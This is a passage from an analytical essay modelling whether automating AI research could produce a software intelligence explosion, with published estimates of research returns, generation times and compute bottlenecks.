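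Duplicated effort doesn't move the threshold, but it makes r matter less both above and below it. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.4, each doubling takes 0.91 times as long as the last instead of 0.82, and the series adds up to 1,060 days.

### What kind of threshold this is

Ideas still get harder to find when r is above 1. At r = 1.4, with λ = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.64 times as much research labour as the last. But each doubling also halves the compute an AI researcher needs, so the next doubling takes only 0.82 times as much compute as the last. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much labour and 1.35 times as much compute as the last. Above the threshold, then, each further doubling takes less compute even though it takes more researcher-hours, which is the most precise sense in which self-improvement could become "cheap". But these are doublings of efficiency, and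 a developer still needs a scaling law or something like it to work out how much capability each one adds.

Whether r exceeds 1 depends on how fast ideas in a research field get harder to find and how well its researchers can divide the work, not on AI reaching a particular level of intelligence. In AI software, r may have been above 1 for decades without causing an explosion, because better software did not produce more human researchers. An r above 1 starts to matter only as AI takes over the research.

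A developer who watched the first few doublings could hardly tell whether r was just below or just above the threshold, so crossing it would not look like a jump. If the first doubling takes 100 days, ten doublings take 1,185 days when r is 0.95 and 866 days when r is 1.05. Efficiency would reach infinity in the second case, but only after more than eight years.

### Full automation as the trigger

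For Eth and Davidson, the self-improvement loop closes when AI can do every task in AI research and development. They call such AI ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation). Until ASARA exists, people still have to do some of the tasks, so research labour does not grow in proportion to the efficiency of AI.

In the first of two stages in Eth and Davidson's account, a developer that has just trained ASARA can use the same chips to run a very large number of copies, because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. In March 2025, they estimated that the compute used to train a frontier model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and expected this to rise to many millions within a few years. The sudden increase in research labour would speed up progress once, whatever the value of r. They thought software efficiency was doubling about every six months and guessed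 that the doubling time might fall to one or two months.

In the second stage, r determines whether progress keeps speeding up. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but AI software would still improve about 30-fold in a bit less than a year. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

In the first year, the starting speed can matter more than r. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes only three days. Progress slows from the start, but the first year still brings 30 doublings, or about five years of progress at the 2025 rate. The second year brings about one and a half years' worth. People might find this harder to adapt to than an explosion that starts with a doubling time of 100 days and an r of 1.05.

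One reason to doubt the initial jump is that the first system able to do all the research might need enormous amounts of compute for each task. If it has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson reply that running costs were falling about fourfold a year, so the shortage of AI labour would not last long. The transition could also start well before full automation. When AI does 95% of the tasks, people can put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5%, if those who did the other work can switch.

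Eth and Davidson also expect r to fall eventually. Fixed hardware can run only a finite number of different programs, so there is a best possible one, and progress must slow as researchers approach it. Nobody knows how far above the first ASARA this limit is.

They based the constant r in their model partly on evidence from other technologies. The costs of transistors and solar panels, for example, have fallen for decades by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, since it concerns production more than research, and that a different relationship could overturn their analysis.

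The condition r > 1 applies to software alone, with the amount of hardware fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to several research sectors that help each other, in an economy where higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. An r below 1 for software would therefore not rule out acceleration if people kept improving chips and building more of them.

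### How many researchers can work at once

The standard model also assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers using today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. But the growth equation allows this if L is large enough.

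AI research has steps of this kind too. Each stage of a training run uses the results of the stage before, so more chips allow more runs at once but can't shorten a single run indefinitely. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating each other's experiments and find a way to combine their results.

Trammell adds "parallelisation technology" to the model, meaning the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at the same time. If it improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than the supply of researchers grows but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

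This weakens forecasts that rely on past values of r. Suppose λ was 0.7 and β was 0.5 while the number of researchers grew slowly, so r was 1.4. If λ falls to 0.4 when millions of AI researchers join, r falls to 0.8, and the earlier data would not have shown that this was coming. But AI researchers can share code, notes and whole contexts instantly, so Trammell expects them to be much easier to coordinate than people, at least at first. He still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed problem, such as training NanoGPT faster, and measuring when additional agents stop helping.

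### Why generation time matters

The growth equation models improvement as continuous, as if every discovery immediately made all the AI researchers more efficient. In practice, developers have to build discoveries into a new system before it can help with the next round. Ord (2026) works out what difference this makes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent of A in the equation for dA/dt. Once C·A is substituted for L, this exponent is 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r have their threshold at 1, but their values differ elsewhere. If λ is 1, for example, Ord's r is 1.29 when λ ÷ β is 1.4, and 1.67 when λ ÷ β is 3. Outside this paragraph, r always means λ ÷ β.

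Ord first shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. This happens, for example, if the growth rate of A is proportional to the logarithm of A. Ord suggests this could happen if each researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew. In the continuous model this is a narrow case, and a small amount of duplicated effort could prevent it.

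When improvement comes in separate generations, efficiency can grow much faster than exponentially and will normally still be finite on every date, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period. If each generation takes three months, and the first doubles efficiency once, the second doubles it twice, the third three times, and so on, efficiency is 1,024 times as high after one year and 69 billion times as high after two.

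Growth can reach infinity on a fixed date only if the generation time, which is how long one turn of the loop takes, shrinks towards zero. Ord illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who expected self-improving AI to arrive between 1991 and 2045 (*The time scale of artificial intelligence*, 1985). Suppose AI researchers take over the work of making computers faster, and their first doubling of speed takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on, with the total approaching four years. In the growth equation, λ is 1 and β is 0, so ideas never get harder to find. Real chips have needed more and more researchers and money for each doubling, so they would not follow this series.

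Ord proves that growth reaches infinity on a fixed date only if the generation times have a finite sum and the total gain is unlimited. Generation times that shrink towards zero too slowly don't have a finite sum. If they are 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, ten generations take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 years and a million take 14.4 years. The total has no upper limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many generations have passed. If the sum is finite, the gains don't have to get larger, because adding the same amount of capability in every generation would be enough.

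Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. In the three-month example, every generation takes three months, but the average doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5, then 1, then 0.75, and continues towards zero. A falling doubling time therefore does not show that efficiency will become infinite in a finite time.

### How far training time can fall

This problem soon appears in the table of doubling times. With r at 1.4, the tenth doubling takes 17 days. If the developer needs a new three-month training run to benefit from each doubling, that pace is impossible. The developer could put several doublings into one run, improve the system without retraining it, or shorten the runs.

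Davidson examined the objection in a rough research note, *Will the need to retrain AI models from scratch block a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), and concluded that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it. His theoretical analysis assumes that training runs get shorter as software improves. In a numerical model, retraining made the explosion take about three times as long if the first run lasted 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasted 30 days. The explosion lasted more than ten months in the 100-day case and more than seven in the 30-day case, unless he chose very extreme values for the other quantities.

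However, a developer that uses efficiency gains to shorten its training runs gives up some improvement in its models. If training becomes four times as efficient, the developer can produce an equally good model in 25 days instead of 100, or a better one in the same 100 days. It can also compromise with a 50-day run, equivalent to 200 days at the old efficiency. Eth and Davidson note that developers have so far generally been more excited by better models than by cheaper ones.

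Ord thinks generation times will reach a minimum. Some loops are very short. An AI agent may take seconds to rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions. But such loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and Ord expects their gains to run out quickly unless the underlying model also improves. Improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades.

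If each generation multiplies efficiency by the same factor, this minimum means that progress goes through four phases. It is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. It then accelerates as AI shortens the generations, and becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, when they can't get any shorter. Finally, it levels off near some limit on capability. On this view, Davidson's account of the acceleration and Ord's account of how it ends can both be right.

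The difference between infinite and fast growth may not matter much to people living through it. If the shortest possible generation is 30 days and each generation doubles efficiency, efficiency can still rise about 4,000-fold in a year. Ord makes the same point with a simpler case, in which AI makes research ten times as fast and nothing else changes, so each year brings a decade of progress.

Ord's result matters more for interpreting measurements. If r is constant, as the standard model assumes, an r above 1 today implies that growth will accelerate to infinity. If the relationship can take other forms, we can't tell from measurements over a limited period whether there will be an explosion, because later changes can reverse the outcome. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Under the standard model, this pattern would imply that capability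 is heading for infinity. But if the monthly growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, capability is about 310 times as high after a year and remains finite on every later date.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* still treats an r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but recommends also tracking how r changes and how far the generation time can fall. It suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord said self-improvement probably would not lead to an intelligence explosion, but that one was still credible.

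### More efficient is not the same as more intelligent

Ord also objects that the standard model does not describe an intelligence explosion. A is the efficiency of the software, so when A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, each as intelligent as before. He calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He considers the model something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so when that brought more progress. But nobody has yet properly modelled the growth of intelligence itself.

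Eth and Davidson deal with this by counting any improvement as one doubling of software if it increases AI's research output as much as running twice as many copies would. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a new model makes each AI researcher twice as productive, so that research goes twice as fast. A developer would need four times as many copies of the old model to match that speed, so the new model counts as two doublings.

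This definition accounts for intelligence, but it makes A much harder to measure. Researchers can measure the compute needed to reach a fixed loss, but can't easily determine how many copies of last year's model would do as much research as one copy of this year's. For some problems there may be no such number, because no group of weaker researchers would find the answer. An estimate of r based on training efficiency alone leaves out gains from greater intelligence.

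An efficiency explosion could also leave AI worse than people at some kinds of work. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Ord points out that even unlimited efficiency might not help with work that nobody knows how to grade automatically.

Time horizons have a related problem. A model that never failed at the kinds of task METR uses would have an infinite time horizon, but it could still be poor at learning from few examples or coming up with original ideas. A later model could also solve much harder problems with less compute.

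## Estimating the returns to AI research from past progress

The definition of r is the same whether people or AI systems do the research, so analysts can estimate it from the progress people have already made. Most central estimates for AI software are above 1, the level at which fully automated research would speed itself up. But most of the intervals around them include values below 1, and a reasonable change in the data can move an estimate from one side of 1 to the other.

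### Dividing one growth rate by another

The quickest method is to divide the past growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input over the same period. Analysts usually state both rates in natural logarithms, so a yearly doubling is 0.69 and a yearly tripling is 1.10.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts efficiency growth at 0.92 a year, which means that a fixed result takes 2.5 times less compute each year. The research input is the staff of leading AI companies, which has grown by 0.86 a year, or 2.4-fold, since late 2022. This gives

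r = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of cumulative research input then makes AI 2.1 times as efficient. If each doubling made AI exactly twice as efficient, automated research would proceed at a constant pace.

The 0.92 figure is a weighted average of four estimates, the largest of which is thirteen times the smallest. The table divides each estimate by the same staff growth.

| How efficiency was measured | Growth per year, in logarithms | As a factor | r |
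|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed GPQA Diamond score, open models, without cheaper hardware | 1.17 | 3.2 | 1.36 |
| Training compute for a fixed loss in language models | 0.99 | 2.7 | 1.15 |
| Training compute for a fixed score in image recognition | 0.92 | 2.5 | 1.07 |
| Training compute in language models, counting only gains that are the same at every scale | 0.09 | 1.1 | 0.10 |

Tadepalli gives the first estimate half the weight, because the number of AI researchers a data centre can run depends on how much compute each one needs. The plausible range for efficiency growth is 0.42 to 2.02, which puts r between 0.49 and 2.35. If researchers never duplicated each other's work, each doubling of efficiency would take about twice as long as the one before if r were 0.49, and two-thirds as long if r were 2.35.

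The estimate of research input growth can also determine whether r is above or below 1. With efficiency growth at 0.92, r is 1.44 if input grows by 0.64 a year, the low end of Tadepalli's range, and 0.80 if it grows by 1.15, the high end. When Tadepalli varied both rates at random, r had a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 and exceeded 1 in 56% of the draws. That share depends on the ranges chosen for the two rates, so it is not the probability that r exceeds 1. The two rates also come from different periods. The staff figures start in late 2022, the price data cover April 2024 to November 2025, and the other three series begin in 2012.

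### When division gives the wrong answer

Dividing the rates works best when efficiency and research input have both grown exponentially for a long time. It fails, for example, for a research team that never grows but still finds improvements every year. The team's input growth is zero, so r comes out infinite no matter how quickly the team is running out of ideas.

Something similar happens with Stockfish. Between 2013 and 2024 its efficiency grew by 55% a year, while the number of tests its developers ran, a measure of research input, grew by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho instead fitted the growth equation to 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency, using a statistical model that allows for noise and for occasional jumps like the one in 2020. They estimated λ, the effect of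 extra research effort on the pace of progress, at 0.39, and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, at 0.48. Their r is therefore 0.83, about a third of the simple ratio. With these exponents, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, so the 55% growth would have to slow.

The standard error of this estimate is 0.15, which Tadepalli converts into a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12. The estimate assumes that testing drives progress and not the reverse. If developers run more tests when they have promising ideas, the effect of testing could be larger or smaller than estimated.

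### Estimates for AI and related software

Few fields have records as detailed as Stockfish's. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress for four other fields, so they used Bayesian inference. They started with a 90% probability that r was between 0.03 and 37, then narrowed that range using the average rate. They measured research input by the number of people who had published papers in each field.

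The results depend heavily on the accuracy of that single rate. The highest estimate, 3.5, is for SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. It assumes that these programs double in efficiency every two years. Erdil and colleagues inferred this by combining the usual two-year doubling time for chips with a paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware to progress.

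*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applied the method to language models, using the number of papers on both language processing and deep learning as the input. Its central estimate is 1.89. For computer vision, it obtained 1.26, whereas the earlier survey found 1.44 from the same kind of data.

Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is 1 to 4, based on several sources and their own judgement. The estimates for computer vision and chess are at the low end, and a rough calculation for algorithms in general is at the high end. The median algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, so r would be about 4. They advise treating this figure with particular caution.

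They then argue that estimates based on training efficiency leave out other kinds of progress. Post-training methods multiply the gains from better pretraining, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Their evidence is an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training was worth a threefold increase in compute each year, about as much as better training algorithms. New capabilities might double r again, but this is a guess.

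Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) also starts from computer vision. Tadepalli lists its central value as 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

| Source | Field | Research input | r | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Idea Production* | chess (Stockfish) | tests run | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | computer vision | authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
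| *Estimating Idea Production* | reinforcement learning, use of data | authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | SAT solvers | authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | linear programming | authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | not listed | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
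| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | several measures | 1–4 | best guess |
| Tadepalli | mostly language models | company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

The table is weaker evidence for an r above 1 than it looks. Three rows concern computer vision, and six use the same method of counting papers or their authors. Only the chess estimate comes from a detailed record of progress, and it is below 1. But Stockfish is a poor guide to language models, since most of its progress came from conventional programming and the best chess programs have little room left to improve.

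### What counts as research input

AI companies spend more on compute for research than on researchers, so a count of staff leaves out the larger input. Ho and Whitfill tested how much this matters with data on OpenAI since November 2022. Its spending on compute grew by 1.3 a year in logarithms and its staff by 0.85. They gave compute a weight of 0.67, based on its share of research spending:

growth of research input = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

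They put efficiency growth at 1.1 a year. This makes r 1.29 (1.1 ÷ 0.85) if staff is the only input, and 0.96 if compute is included. Their range for the weight, 0.59 to 0.75, gives values of r from 0.99 to 0.93, all just below 1. The estimate with compute applies when staff and compute grow together, and the returns are lower if only research labour grows.

Leaving out research done elsewhere biases the estimate in the other direction. Language models use residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a network, and this idea owes a lot to computer vision research. OpenAI's researchers also read academic papers. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the leading companies, so including it would lower the growth of input and raise r. The effect could be large. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23%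 a year, and dividing the same efficiency growth by that rate gives an r of 4.4.

Neither staff count includes research by AI systems, an omission that mattered little until recently. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report, citing Anthropic's figures, that AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Anyone who divides this year's progress by the growth in human staff will mistake the AI systems' work for higher returns. To avoid this, Chan and colleagues want companies to disclose how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers.

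### Gains that came from larger training runs

Software and compute improved together over the years these estimates cover. Some software gains, such as the Transformer's growing advantage over older designs, depended on larger training runs. Chan and colleagues therefore warn that past data may overstate r for a period when hardware is fixed.

The lowest estimate in Tadepalli's average, 0.09 a year, leaves out every gain that varies with scale. This probably overcorrects. If a new method cuts the compute needed for a medium-sized run by a factor of 50 and for a large run by a factor of 500, a developer whose compute is fixed at the larger size still gets the full factor of 500. Only the increase from 50 to 500 depends on growing compute. The correct r for fixed compute therefore probably lies between the 0.10 in the first table and the values that count all past gains, but nobody has measured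 it.

Finding such methods may also require a lot of compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes research suggesting that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. A developer with fixed hardware might then make fewer of these discoveries, even with many more researchers.

Most of the estimates also use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on running efficiency. The two have grown at similar rates where researchers have compared them. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that in image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. For language models, the rates of 0.99 and 1.17 in the first table are also fairly close. Training efficiency is therefore a usable substitute, though the price data for language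 models cover less than two years.

### Falling research productivity in other fields

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues found that several fields, including agriculture and drug development, needed more and more research to keep progress steady. They also studied the whole American economy, measuring output by total factor productivity, the amount produced with given quantities of labour and capital. *Estimating Idea Production* reports that this productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research input grew by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27, and Bloom and colleagues' own method gives about 0.32. If AI software had returns that low and λ were 1, each doubling of efficiency would take more than four times as long as the last.

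However, r can be high even when research productivity is falling. Chips kept doubling in performance about every two years even though semiconductor research became much less productive. Performance grew by 0.35 a year in logarithms while research effort grew by about 0.07, so r was about 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of about 5 for graphics chips and 7 for computing hardware over a longer period. They caution that both may be too high, because factories also cut costs through experience and larger production volumes.

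The economy-wide figures also show how hard it is to establish that research input causes progress at all. Productivity and the number of researchers both rose so steadily that their correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of data are only about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent observations. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the growth equation, they could not rule out that λ was zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that adding researchers had no effect. Most people would reject that conclusion, but on grounds other than these data. For Stockfish, where the amount of testing varied more, the same test gave clearer evidence of an effect (p = 0.004). The test cannot be applied to the estimates for language models, because they use only an average rate of progress.

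### Applying past returns to automated research

Using these values to forecast an intelligence explosion assumes that the returns to human research will also hold for AI researchers, including those more capable than people. Ho and Whitfill point out that economists developed the growth equation for economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Automation could increase research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years. Some of the fitted exponents are already hard to believe. In several fields the central estimate of λ is above 1, which means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress.

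Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how many improvements they find, or testing how well methods discovered in small training runs work in large ones. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic about what such experiments can settle in the next year or two, because today's AI systems probably cannot do all the research themselves. The returns to these systems may diminish even if the returns to a system that could do all the research would not. This objection applies mainly to experiments with AI researchers, so an experiment with human researchers could still show how much compute limits progress.

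### How soon the pace could increase tenfold

Chan and colleagues calculate what the published values would imply if AI did all the research. They average Ho and Whitfill's exponents for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is 1.39. Each time efficiency doubles, the pace of progress rises by a factor of 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The pace is ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and round up to nine doublings:

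4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) = about 17 months

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, provided that r stays at its estimated level and nothing else, such as compute or data, limits progress. Chan and colleagues add that the intervals for two of the three fields include values below 1.

The table repeats the calculation with other exponents, keeping the first doubling at 4.5 months.

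| Assumptions | Doublings needed | Time until the pace is tenfold | Gain in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 (r = 1.39) | 8.5 | 17 months | 360-fold |
| Both exponents halved (r = 1.39) | 17 | 32 months | 130,000-fold |
| β = 1.01, r = 1.89 | 3.7 | 9 months | 13-fold |
| β = 1.01, r = 1.07 | 47 | 7 years | 10¹⁴-fold |

The second row has the same r as the first but takes almost twice as long, because the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, not only on their ratio. That is a problem for the forecast, because the data determine the ratio better than either exponent. In the last row, r is above 1, but software would have to become 100 trillion times as efficient before the pace rose tenfold. Progress could easily reach some limit before then.

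The starting pace matters as much as the exponents. A doubling time of 4.5 months is half the nine months behind the estimates for computer vision. Starting from nine months would double all the times in the table, raising the main result to almost three years. But Chan and colleagues start from today's pace. If full automation immediately made research several times faster, as Eth and Davidson expect, the pace would reach ten times today's much sooner.

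## Allowing for scarce compute and for tasks only people can do

Chan and colleagues' 17-month estimate assumes that labour is the only input to AI research and that AI supplies all of it. In practice, researchers also need compute for experiments, and people still do some of the work. If compute or people's time stays scarce, an r above 1 may not be enough to keep progress accelerating.

### How far extra labour goes on fixed compute

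Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month. It then adds AI systems that bring its research workforce to 10,000, but it gets no more chips. If every idea needs its own experiment, the company can still test only 100 ideas a month. If the new researchers can settle most questions by reasoning or with tiny experiments, it may be able to evaluate many times more.

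Economists describe the cases in between with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs uses σ% more compute per researcher. The usual formula, with equal weight on both inputs, is

research effort = (½·K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the compute for experiments and L is research labour, both as multiples of today's amounts. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table keeps K at 1.

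| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.89 | 7.3 | 30 | about 325 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | 3,200 | no limit |

A 10,000-fold increase is plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model writes around 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, that output would equal the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now.

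When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and because ideas keep getting harder to find, the growth rate must eventually fall, however high r is. The only exception is a field where ideas get easier to find, and there human researchers could cause an explosion on their own. When σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still r > 1. When σ is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so r times that weight must exceed 1.

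Even when σ = 1, the condition is hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two-thirds, based on its share of research spending, which leaves a third for labour. This lowers their central estimates of r from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. With these weights, the unadjusted r would have to be above 3 to meet the condition.

But an input's share of spending may be a poor guide to how much it contributes. In a note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) guesses that overall research would go twice as fast once AI had made researchers about 3.5 times as productive. At σ = 1, this implies a weight of 0.55 for labour, so r would only have to exceed 1.8. With a weight of one-third, researchers would have to be eight times as productive for research to go twice as fast.

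### Opposite answers from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to measure σ for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers. If σ is 0.5, a company uses about three times as much compute per researcher, so its spending on compute falls relative to wages. If σ is 2, it uses 100 times as much, so its spending on compute rises relative to wages. Plotting the logarithm of compute per researcher against the logarithm of the ratio of wages to compute prices gives a line whose slope is σ.

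Whitfill and Wu ran the analysis once with research compute measured in FLOP and once with it measured as the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of the largest training runs. Under the second measure, each experiment takes more compute as frontier models grow.

| Data used | σ, compute in FLOP | σ, frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
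| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with a different compute price | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two methods disagree because a FLOP became much cheaper over the period, while a frontier-size experiment became more expensive. Companies also spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If compute is measured in FLOP, that share grew as the price fell, as it would if compute could replace labour. If it is measured in experiments, companies spent a larger share on something whose price was rising, as they would if they could not do without it.

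The choice matters because fixed compute would hardly hold back an intelligence explosion if σ is 2.58, but would stop one almost immediately if σ is near zero. Whitfill and Wu point out that the data on FLOP are better, but if this version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed σ.

Both figures depend on the weak assumption that research compute was one-third of training compute for every company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they based this ratio on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute on the rest of its R&D that year as on final training runs, though part of the difference may arise because the press report probably counted many experiments as training. Using the wrong ratio would not affect σ if the error was constant, but it would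 if the true ratio changed over the decade.

The problem is worst for the frontier version. The number of frontier-size experiments depends on research compute divided by training compute, and the assumption fixes that ratio. The number of experiments therefore never changes in the data, which provide little evidence of how companies would respond if it did. The estimate near zero is a reason to take the compute bottleneck seriously, but it doesn't measure how severe the bottleneck is.

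### Whether small experiments are enough

Readers on the EA Forum, where Whitfill and Wu had posted a draft, objected that better algorithms make experiments cheaper too. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, the effective price of research compute has fallen much faster than the price of a FLOP. Correcting for this gives the 0.89 in the last row of the table, with a standard error of 0.10. Because 0.89 is slightly below 1, research effort would have a ceiling, but at about 325 times today's level.

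The objection also changes the condition for an explosion. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Research effort then doubles whatever σ is, and r > 1 is again enough for an explosion. If experiments gain less from better software than AI researchers do, and σ is below 1, the slower gain in experiments limits the growth of research effort.

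This argument fails if experiments have to stay near frontier size. Better algorithms make each experiment more informative, but developers also use them in their largest runs, so the number of frontier-size experiments stays the same. A developer could avoid this for a while by training models of a fixed capability with less and less compute, but then its models wouldn't become more capable.

So the dispute is largely about whether small experiments can predict what works in large runs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that they can. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments were possible, yet algorithms did not improve more slowly. This is a good argument against a very low σ, but the number of AI researchers grew rapidly over the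 same years and may have made up for the scarcity of large experiments.

Direct evidence on whether small experiments predict results at scale is mixed. Researchers routinely use scaling laws to predict the loss of a large run from small ones, and OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's results from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. But Josephson describes evidence that the most valuable improvements at scale are also the most expensive to find, and some of the reinforcement learning methods that Khatri and colleagues tested did better than others with little compute but worse with a lot. Testing at several small sizes may be a partial answer. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already growing across very small runs, though a researcher who tested both at only one small size would have missed that growth and underestimated the Transformer.

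Forethought also questions σ values borrowed from other industries. Epoch AI had cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which implies that unlimited labour could speed up AI research only about sixfold. Forethought thinks any ceiling below tenfold is implausible, because unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of code. Such estimates also come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher.

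Forethought concludes from these arguments that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would mean that compute limits an explosion only in its later stages. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. These estimates are judgements, and the argument about the ceiling relies on intuitions about a situation nobody has observed.

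The ceilings in the first table assume fixed compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If a company had four times as much compute for experiments, every ceiling would be four times as high. A low σ therefore prevents software from accelerating on its own, but progress can continue at a pace set by new data centres.

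### Two conditions instead of one

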